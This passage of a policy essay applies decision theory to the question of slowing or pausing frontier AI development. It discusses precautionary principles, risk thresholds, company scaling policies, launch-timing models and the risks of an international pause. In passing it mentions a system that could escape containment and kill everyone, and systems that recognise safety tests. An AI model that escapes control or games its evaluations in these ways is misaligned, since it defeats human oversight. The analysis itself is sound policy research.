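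With no range of probabilities at all, one could treat every state as equally likely, which is known as the principle of insufficient reason. The slowdown then has an expected value of 62, the stop 40 and full speed 33. But the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we split "not fixable" into three states, such as a rogue AI, an engineered plague and a war between machines, each of the five states gets a probability of one fifth. The slowdown's expected value falls to 37 and the stop has the highest value, although we have changed only how we describe the possible disasters.

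The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested taking a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases, as a compromise between hope and fear. Here his rule selects full speed if the best case gets more than 40 percent of the weight, and the stop if it gets less. It never selects the slowdown, because it ignores the middle column, where the slowdown has its main advantage.

### How one payoff can change the verdict

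The case for a permanent stop depends on the assumption that a slowdown would do no good if the danger could not be fixed. But people might use the two years to discover that it could not be fixed, and then stop. Suppose that outcome is worth 42, slightly more than stopping now, because better models would have brought small gains in the meantime. The slowdown's worst case is then better than the stop's, and the slowdown is also better in the other two states, so no sensible rule would favour stopping now.

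The regret rule is fragile in a different way. Barnett expects developers to fix dangers as they arise, as aircraft engineers did. If full speed is worth 50 instead of 0 for that reason when the danger is fixable, its largest regret falls to 40, the same as the slowdown's, and the two options tie. The rule's result can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. If a fourth option is worth 70 when the danger is not fixable and nothing otherwise, the slowdown's largest regret rises to 70. The stop then ranks first with a largest regret of 60, even though the new option that caused the change ranks last.

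The optimist's choice is no more robust. If waiting lowers the payoff by 2 points instead of 5 when AI is safe, the slowdown's expected value rises to almost 96, just above that of full speed. The worried person's choice of the slowdown over full speed is much more robust. It changes only if the slowdown's payoff in the middle column falls from 90 to below 15, which could happen if developers wasted the time or a reckless rival took the lead.

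### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with unknown probabilities through a precautionary principle. In its weak form, uncertainty does not justify inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, states that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hardly anyone disagrees with this, but it does not specify how much to do. In its strong form, nobody may introduce a new technology until its developers have shown that it is safe. The 1998 Wingspread Statement came close to this by placing the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

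Versions of the principle also differ in what triggers it. *Precautionary Principle*, a set of notes, outlines the philosopher Neil Manson's framework, in which the harm must be bad enough and the evidence for it good enough. The harm might have to be serious, irreversible or bad enough to make civilisation collapse, and the evidence might have to show only that it is possible, or that its probability is more than negligible. If mere possibility is enough, the principle applies to almost anything. Extinction from AI also meets the stricter test, since the median researcher gave it or a similar disaster a 5 percent chance.

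In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but it also lets patients die while they wait for good ones. Applied to AI, the principle forbids full-speed development because it might cause extinction. It also forbids the slowdown, which might lead to 12.4 million more deaths or give a careless rival the lead, and a permanent stop, which might leave humanity defenceless against an engineered plague. People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually considering only one of these dangers.

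In 2004, the transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed replacing the precautionary principle with a proactionary principle, which places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology and requires them to count the benefits that people would lose. Counting those benefits is useful, but a strict version of the principle would forbid the slowdown until someone proved that superintelligence was dangerous. Nobody can prove that in advance, and nobody can provide the proof of safety that the strong precautionary principle would demand before allowing superintelligence. Each principle therefore rules against whichever side has to supply the proof, whatever the actual risks and benefits are.

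### When avoiding the worst case makes sense

Sunstein nevertheless defends precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody knows. The argument goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the maximin rule was reasonable when three conditions hold together: we cannot assign reliable probabilities, we care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could end in something we can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions. He imagines a choice between option A, with outcomes of $100 or a bullet, and option B, with outcomes of $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nearly everyone would choose B if they had no idea of the odds. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any frightening story could determine policy.

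Sunstein considers several objections to the rule. One is that it is trivial when its conditions hold, because people should obviously avoid a catastrophe if they lose almost nothing by doing so. But real precautions are expensive, and a society that paid to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe might have no money left to address harms that are 90 percent likely. Another objection is that the rule requires infinite risk aversion, because it would have us give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that under deep uncertainty we do not know that the chance is slight. He concedes that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

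He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up very large gains. The permanent stop fails the second condition because it gives up 60 of 100 points if AI is safe, while the slowdown gives up only 5. Maximin ranks the slowdown and full speed equally, because both have a worst case of 0. A common refinement breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst cases, which are 90 for the slowdown and 0 for full speed.

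An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a maximin approach, provided that regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. A regulation that didn't reduce that risk would only delay the benefits. Sunstein also warns regulators not to ignore the best case, which for AI may include miracles.

### Absolute limits on risk

A regulator can set a limit on risk and forbid anything above it, instead of weighing risks against benefits each time. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) gives the usual reason for making such limits depend on the size of the disaster. The worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

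*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the numerical limits on risk that many industries already have. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

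Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying that way equals the risk of extinction. The main case in Jones's work on safety spending is a 1 percent risk over ten years, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the level British regulators consider unacceptable for a nuclear plant.

Dam safety rules also take account of how many people could die at once. The US Bureau of Reclamation aims for fewer than about 0.001 expected deaths a year at each of its dams. A failure that would kill 100 people should therefore have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000, and one that would kill 1,000 people should have a yearly chance below 1 in a million. If the same rule covered the deaths of all 8.2 billion people, the yearly chance of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 8 trillion. Nobody could show that any powerful new technology meets that limit.

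These limits suit nuclear plants and dams because society can get electricity and water in other ways. They can give strange results for a technology that also saves lives. About 0.76 percent of people die each year. If AI prevented a fifth of these deaths, it would lower the average person's yearly risk of dying by 0.15 percentage points, more than the 0.1 points that Jones's extinction risk adds. The British limit would forbid this AI even though it makes the average person less likely to die. Someone who also cares about future generations might still want to forbid it.

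The level of a limit is somewhat arbitrary. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits range from a yearly chance of 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The total risk allowed also depends on how many dangers each limit covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A separate limit of 30 in a million for each of a hundred dangers would allow far more risk in total.

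A government can also set a limit on the risk of extinction, rule out the options that exceed it, and choose the remaining option with the highest expected value. On the optimist's probabilities, the chance of extinction is 5 percent at full speed, 2 percent with the slowdown and zero with the stop. With no limit, the optimist would choose full speed; with a limit of 3 percent, the slowdown; and with a limit of 1 percent, the stop. People seem to like this kind of rule in other settings. In experiments that Sunstein cites, most participants who had to divide up goods wanted the highest average, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum.

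### Limits for frontier AI

Regulators can set limits for AI on computing power, on capabilities or on risk itself. Computing power is the easiest to measure but is the weakest indicator of danger. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that need closer scrutiny. A capability limit might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk limit might be a given increase in the probability that someone succeeds in making one.

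Koessler and colleagues think that risk limits are the right standard in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for companies to follow them mechanically. They recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. Choosing the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a lucrative model, that the risk is acceptable after all. But it gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask different assessors about different steps toward harm, such as acquiring a weapon and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

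Setting a limit still requires weighing benefits, because greater benefits justify a higher limit. Maritime regulators, for example, used airlines' revenue to measure aviation's benefit per death and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect the value of a fundamental scientific advance. *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) defines "Silicon Boundaries" as the points beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits, so locating them requires estimating both.

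Companies' own frameworks now include benefits more openly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer contains the company's earlier promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. The company now publishes regular risk reports, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It may argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies already create, but if that argument plays a major role, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can therefore declare the industry's total risk unacceptably high and still go ahead.

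In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its deployed models outweighed the identified risks, according to Webull. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the company for reporting both absolute and marginal risk, but regrets that the trust did not ask for an outside review. Marginal risk is a poor basis for a whole industry's decisions, because every company in a dangerous race could pass a marginal-risk test.

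Anthropic still sometimes holds models back. One of its thresholds is that AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. By the end of the month it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

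OpenAI relies more on capability limits. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Reaching that level did not rule out a release, but it did require stronger safeguards. The company's new monitoring needs about 20 percent more computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has since proposed, in *People must remain in control of the future*, limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

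The EU's rules leave less room for weighing benefits at the last minute. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is, according to the European Commission, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed. Each company chooses its own level of acceptable risk, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must do so in advance, with measurable tiers based on capabilities. A company can therefore consider benefits when it sets its criteria, but it cannot relax them because a particular model looks valuable.

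### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Even a government that has probabilities may find that expected value gives no usable answer. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss from climate change could be infinite if the probability of a disaster falls slowly enough as the disaster gets worse. Statisticians say that a distribution with this slow decline has a fat tail. Weitzman called his result a dismal theorem.

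Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of losing half of all consumption, a 0.5 percent chance of losing three quarters, a 0.25 percent chance of losing seven eighths, and so on. With γ = 2, utility contains the term −1/c, so each halving of consumption c doubles the size of that term. A fall in consumption from 1 to a half lowers utility by 1, a fall to a quarter lowers it by 3, and a fall to an eighth lowers it by 7. Multiplied by their probabilities, these losses are 0.01, 0.015 and 0.0175, and later ones approach 0.02. Since the list never ends, the total expected loss is infinite, and society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk slightly. If the probability instead fell by three quarters at each step, the total would be only about 0.027, compared with a utility of 6 for a year of ordinary American life in Jones's model. We have hardly any data about the worst disasters, so we cannot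 tell which of the two cases applies.

William Nordhaus and other economists replied that the infinity comes from the utility function, which treats near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. People accept small risks of death every day, so they don't regard death as infinitely bad. In Jones's models, extinction has a utility of zero, which makes it a large but finite loss. Weitzman accepted that there must be some limit on the loss, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where we set it. He also listed other possible disasters with fat tails, including "runaway computer systems". If several dangers each justify unlimited spending, a government cannot use the theorem to decide how to divide its money between them.

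The benefits of AI can cause the same problem, as the singularity does in Jones's model when γ is 1 or less. If an economist limits the losses but not the gains, that assumption already settles the result in favour of AI.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Finite values can also produce strange results. If the future could hold 10^23 lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing it is worth 100 billion lives in expectation, about twelve times the number of people now alive. A government that followed expected value strictly should let everyone alive today die for that chance. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In a story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his gun promises the philosopher Pascal a fantastic reward in exchange for his wallet. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

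One reply is to ignore probabilities below some level, such as 1 in 100,000. But if 1,000 companies each impose a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction, the rule lets each one ignore its own risk, even though the combined risk is about 0.1 percent, or 8.2 million expected deaths. The government would have to apply the cut-off to the total, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding risks together.

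Another reply is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. This defeats the mugger's argument, but once the stakes are near the cap, saving another billion lives hardly matters. Some philosophers therefore accept fanaticism, arguing that it is reasonable to exchange any prize for a vastly larger one that is only slightly less likely. Someone who makes this exchange often enough ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize, and it is hard to say at which step they should have refused.

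Fanaticism matters for the slowdown only when someone argues that we should slow down even if the risk of extinction is tiny, because the future is so large. The same reasoning could support speeding up, because there is also a tiny chance that a two-year delay will cause humanity to lose its future. The stakes are equally large on both sides, so the choice depends on which of the two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody knows which one is.

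### Cluelessness

The effects of any large policy continue long after anyone can trace them. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose descendants, a hundred generations later, is Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we have no idea which of our acts are right.

The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel out. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great benefactor, so he could ignore both possibilities. In 2016, Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for cases where the possibilities are symmetrical, but pointed to others where they are not. In those cases, we may have different reasons to expect good and bad effects, and no idea how to weigh them against each other. She called this complex cluelessness.

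An AI slowdown is such a case. It may give governments time to write good laws or to turn AI into a tool of surveillance. It may make the United States and China trust each other more, or it may drive research into secret laboratories. Suppose the long-run effect is either a billion lives saved or a billion lost. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out. If the chance of losing a billion is 51%, the expected loss is 20 million lives, more than the 12.4 million in our earlier estimate for postponed medicines, yet nobody can estimate such a chance to within one percentage point.

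Barnett's focus on the near future is practical, but consequences we can't predict can still matter. Others would use a range of probabilities and recommend an option only if it is better throughout the range. When no option passes that test, either choice is permissible. This reflects the uncertainty but doesn't much help a government that has to choose. A third response is to look for actions that would be useful in many futures, such as training more people to evaluate AI or improving communication between rival states.

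### Considerations that reverse a verdict

Bostrom's *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) compares the problem to hiking with a compass. A hiker carefully works out how much water to carry and which way to turn, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes the earlier calculations worthless. A crucial consideration is an idea or argument that would change a plan's whole direction, not just its details.

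Bostrom's main example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. It could improve medicine and energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons, which is a reason not to. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible ones will develop it, which favors funding. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money only leaves less time to prepare. Then again, nobody will prepare seriously until a large project exists, and a project that starts earlier will take longer, which leaves more time. But superintelligence could protect us from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not protect us from superintelligence, so it would be better to delay nanotechnology until superintelligence exists. Finally, openly opposing the research might alienate the scientists whose help we need. Almost every consideration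 reverses the conclusion, and Bostrom sees no reason to think he has found them all.

Bostrom's views on AI have moved in a similar way. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. In the 2014 talk his best guess was that it should arrive a little more slowly than it otherwise would, because people needed time to prepare. His 2026 paper shows how the interests of people alive today can favour an earlier launch. These positions rest partly on different moral assumptions, so they do not contradict one another, but a government that followed his latest position each time would have changed its policy twice.

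Bostrom suggests some partial remedies. One is to change our estimates by less than a new argument seems to require, because another argument may soon reverse it. Suppose the slowdown appeared to save 4 million lives, until someone found a reason to think it would lose 20 million. If about half of such discoveries turn out to be mistaken, leaving the earlier estimate correct, the government should expect a loss of 8 million lives, not 20 million. Another remedy is to fund more analysis before deciding. Bostrom also advises against acting hastily, especially in ways that nobody can undo. Launching a superintelligence that humans cannot switch off would be irreversible, and a worldwide ban enforced by a permanent authority could be too. A government can end a two-year slowdown early if the reasons for it turn out to be wrong, although it cannot reverse the deaths of people who were waiting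 for a cure.

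## Deciding how fast to go and when to wait

A government that delays superintelligence can still allow it later, but may never be able to reverse a decision to allow it. This gives waiting a value of its own, which economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for choices such as whether to develop wild land, and Claude Henry published much the same idea that year. A developer who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after learning that it was worth more undeveloped. Someone who compares only the average benefits of building and not building overlooks option value and will build too readily.

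On the scale we used earlier, extinction is worth 0, life with today's AI 40 and the best outcome 100. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new system would kill everyone, so launching it now has an expected value of 90. Waiting two years lowers the value of a success to 97, because the benefits arrive later. If people learn nothing in that time and then launch anyway, the expected value is 0.9 × 97, or 87.3, and they should have launched at once. But if two years of research would show for certain whether the system is dangerous, they can launch it if it is safe and keep today's AI if it is not. The expected value is then

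0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 40 = 91.3

so they should wait. The option value is the 4 points that they gain by being able to change their minds. If the research would catch only half of the dangerous systems, the option value falls to 2 points and launching now is better again. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to wait only if people learn enough in the meantime.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

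In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of finding out whether a technology is dangerous. People learn by waiting when time and research reveal its effects without wider use. They learn by doing when the evidence comes from use, as with a rare side effect that appears only after many patients have taken a drug.

Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume learning by waiting in their 2024 article *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology speeds up growth but may turn out to be harmful, and industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. They find that society should adopt it slowly at first and faster later, as people become more confident that it is safe. Faster growth can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the potential damage rises in proportion to its productivity. Companies adopt it too quickly when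 other people bear some of the damage.

Joshua Gans replied in 2025 that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. If people can discover AI's harms only by using it, delay postpones that discovery as well as the benefits. Faster adoption can then be better, especially if people can withdraw the technology when something goes wrong.

Both arguments apply to some kinds of AI. Suppose that a limited release of the system in our example would reveal any danger and lower the value of a success only to 99. If a dangerous system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone during the limited release, the expected value is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 40, or 92.7, which is better than waiting for research. This reasonably describes a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. But if a single copy of a dangerous superintelligence could escape and kill everyone, a limited release is as deadly as a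 full one. The expected value then falls to 89.1, which is worse than waiting for research.

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company is more eager to scale up than society is because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm, and it may know things that the regulator does not. An adaptive speed limit is the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however eager it is. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up by each date and revises the cap as public evidence comes in.

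The limit works well because the company is always allowed to go slower. If even an overeager company wants to hold back, it presumably has bad news, and society would want it to hold back too. The regulator therefore does at least as well as if it controlled the technology using only public evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, under certain conditions, no other policy both guarantees this and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. The proof assumes one company that obeys the limit and a regulator that can measure how far the technology has advanced. The proof also requires a starting probability that the technology is harmful, which is hard to agree on for AI.

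A slowdown that lasts two years whatever happens is not adaptive. The government could come closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy by reviewing the limit every few months, loosening it after good safety results and tightening it after incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

### Bostrom's rule for when to launch

The simple model that gave Bostrom's 97 percent limit allowed only two choices, launching now or never. In his next model, people choose the launch date. Before the launch, they have a yearly chance m₀ of dying. After a successful launch, this falls to a much lower chance m₁, so they then live another 1/m₁ years on average. The launch has a probability p of killing everyone, and safety research makes p fall at a steady rate r.

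Suppose the launch is ready and people consider waiting a little longer. For each year of waiting:

- They have a chance m₀ of dying before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. This loses m₀(1 − p)/m₁ years of life.
- The launch risk falls by r × p, which gains rp/m₁ years.
- They live through the year of waiting itself, which gains one year.

They should wait as long as the gains exceed the loss, and launch when the two are equal. Multiplying everything by m₁ gives m₀(1 − p) = rp + m₁, and solving for p gives

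p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Bostrom again sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10 percent of its value each year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 18.6 percent. That takes 8 months if the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. If the risk is already below 18.6 percent, they should launch immediately.

The wait depends heavily on how quickly safety research works.

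| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When safety research makes little progress, people gain too little by waiting for it. When it makes very fast progress, the risk soon becomes so low that they don't need to wait long. The longest waits come when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. If it starts at 95 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 for this case, an error that a commenter noticed.)

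Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, discounting later years at 3 percent lengthens the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, there is no wait. If people are moderately risk-averse as well, the wait is 1.1 years. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the wait stays between 6.7 and 11.3 years throughout.

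### How the rule changes with the death rate and with what is at stake

Bostrom's model assumes a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. In reality, most people have a low chance of dying for decades, and it then climbs steeply. In the model, about 22 percent of the people now alive, or 1.8 billion, would die within ten years, compared with about 620 million at present death rates. The model therefore makes a short wait look roughly three times as deadly as it is.

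Bostrom does not test this, but we can put the actual death rate of 0.76 percent a year into his formula. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch when it reaches 6 percent instead of 18.6 percent. The wait becomes 11 years instead of 8 months if the risk starts at 20 percent. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is probably a little shorter than 11 years, but still many times longer than Bostrom's.

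The formula changes again for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Individual deaths then don't count against waiting, but other existential risks do. If these have a yearly chance h, another year of waiting gains r × p and loses h(1 − p), so the launch should happen when

p = h/(h + r)

Binder published a model with this rule in 2021, and Bostrom's paper cites it. Under the rule, if the other risks total 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to 0.9 percent, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20 percent.

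| What is at stake | Yearly danger while waiting | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Life expectancy, with today's death rate | 0.76% | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

The same formula suggests why a threatened country might launch too early for everyone else's good. If its government sees a 1 percent chance each year that a war will destroy the country, and cares only about preventing that, it would accept a launch risk of nearly 9 percent, about nine times the level that is best for humanity.

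We can apply all three versions to the two-year slowdown, assuming it delays the launch by two years and the risk falls by 10 percent a year in that time. If the risk starts at 20 percent, launching now gives people an average of 1,120 more years of life. With the slowdown, the average is 1,118 years using Bostrom's death rate and 1,157 using today's. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey, the slowdown lowers the average from 1,330 years to 1,280 using Bostrom's death rate and to 1,325 using today's. But it raises humanity's chance of survival from 95 to 95.8 percent. At that level of risk, the case for the slowdown depends on whether anything matters besides the lifespans of people now alive.

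### A short pause late in development

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall faster once developers have built a very powerful system but not yet released it. Safety researchers could then run the actual system under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail and use it to speed up their own work, instead of guessing what it will be like. Past experience partly supports this. Before 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, and some of those who led the theoretical work of that period have since concluded that it failed.

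In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away and safety work removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for 3.6 months, then at 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that. Those 3.6 months remove 30 percent of the remaining risk, more than the previous five years did. If the risk is 20 percent today, the best pause between building the system and releasing it is about nine months, which lowers the risk from about 15 percent to 9 percent. If the risk is 50 percent today, the best pause is 1.3 years.

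Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers in the 50 percent case could build the system immediately, the best policy in his model is to build it and then pause for the same 1.3 years. On this view, a two-year slowdown starting today would be badly timed, because it would use up people's patience before safety research was most productive. But the advantage of a late pause comes from rates that Bostrom chose for illustration and that nobody has measured.

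Developers could also test the finished system during a late pause. Suppose its risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent, for an average of 25.5 percent, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk. Passing one test lowers the average to about 17 percent and passing a second lowers it to 11, while failing the first raises it to 49. The developers should launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the average risk at launch. People are better off in both scenarios because developers wait longer with the systems that need it. Tests are less useful if a system can recognise them, or if its developers launch it regardless of the results.

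A late pause would also leave time to ask the public. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence.

### How slowing down can add risk

Existential risk can be divided into state risk, which builds up over time, and transition risk, which comes with each change. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use this distinction to argue that faster technological growth can lower the total risk of an existential catastrophe, even if it raises near-term risk.

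Suppose humanity has to pass through ten levels of technology before it is safe. Each year before then carries a 0.5 percent risk, and each step up a level adds 1 percent. At one level a year, the total risk is roughly 15 percent, with 5 points from the ten years and 10 from the ten steps. At half the speed, humanity takes the same steps but spends twenty years in danger, so the total rises to 20 percent. At twice the speed, it falls to 12.5 percent.

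Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies should be willing to spend more on safety, for the same reason as in Jones's models. In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity can build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten this period.

The argument has three weak points when we apply it to AI. First, rushing may make each step more dangerous. If doubling the speed also doubled the risk of each step, the total in our example would rise from 15 to 22.5 percent. Second, there may be no safe level at the end, in which case moving faster only brings the next danger sooner. Third, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider faster growth in technology as a whole, including protective technology. If only frontier AI slowed down, safety research, vaccines and cyber defences could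 still advance, so humanity could reach each new level of AI better protected. The argument is much stronger against a general halt to technology than against the two-year slowdown.

### Risk ceilings and development deadlines

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when a regulator can promise to limit both the danger and the delay. The first promise is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is that no milestone in AI development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The paper's model covers the period from when AI can do all software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, with three quarters of the danger in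 the last three months.

Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if a developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17 months. The deadline is 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

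One way to keep both promises is to spend a year on safety research alone and then resume development at its original speed. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after a year the developer has four times as much. It can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is fully as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of preparation reduces that loss to 4.1 percent.

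These results depend on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. The group supplied the 75 percent probability, the 18 months and the year that a rival would need to catch up. It also judged that strict safety rules would lower the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and works out how productive safety research must be to achieve it. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether a year of safety work would make AI much safer, because that is one of its assumptions. It is more useful for showing how to spend a year of delay. It can still be used this way if 75 percent seems far too high, because the productivity requirements stay the same when the risk at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion.

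Gan's scenario also shows a problem with pausing late. Bostrom's models treat a finished system as harmless until someone launches it, but in Gan's scenario it is dangerous as soon as the developer runs it. If development proceeds at full speed, running the final system for a month would carry about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe, so a pause at that point would come too late. A 12-month pause at the start adds less than 2 percentage points of risk, because the early models are much weaker. But Gan's main scenario assumes that research on early models is as productive as later research and protects fully against later systems, which Bostrom would probably doubt.

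Whether to pause early or late therefore depends on how safely developers can contain an unreleased system. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rely on containment. A government could split the delay, requiring part of it before developers build the most dangerous systems and the rest before they release them.

### How a pause can backfire

Everything so far assumes that a government can get the delay it wants. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond postponing the benefits. Some concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If campaigners demand a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, people may take their later warnings less seriously. A critic in the online discussion of his paper replied that a pause in 2023 might have been too early, but one in 2026 probably would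 not be. Recent incidents make this reply more convincing, though people will be able to identify the best time to pause only in hindsight.

Research could also move to less careful companies, secret laboratories or military projects that the rules exempt. How serious this is depends partly on how fast rivals can catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate an American lead of about six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a country six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it would gradually run out of things to copy. This figure also comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If it is right, a country acting alone has more time than the size of its lead suggests, but still less than two years. Some rules that make the leading country's AI safer could raise the risk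 to the world, because they slow the leader late in development and let a rival catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

An agreement between the two countries avoids this problem but may not last. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can overtake the most advanced AI built before it. In Gan's example, the time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years. That leaves the other country less time to respond, so it has to spend more on monitoring. After about 19 months, five months before a two-year pause would end, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one country. The agreement can last 25 months if both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, and nearly 32 if monitoring costs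 half as much. It should last longer still if it also limits the growth of computing power.

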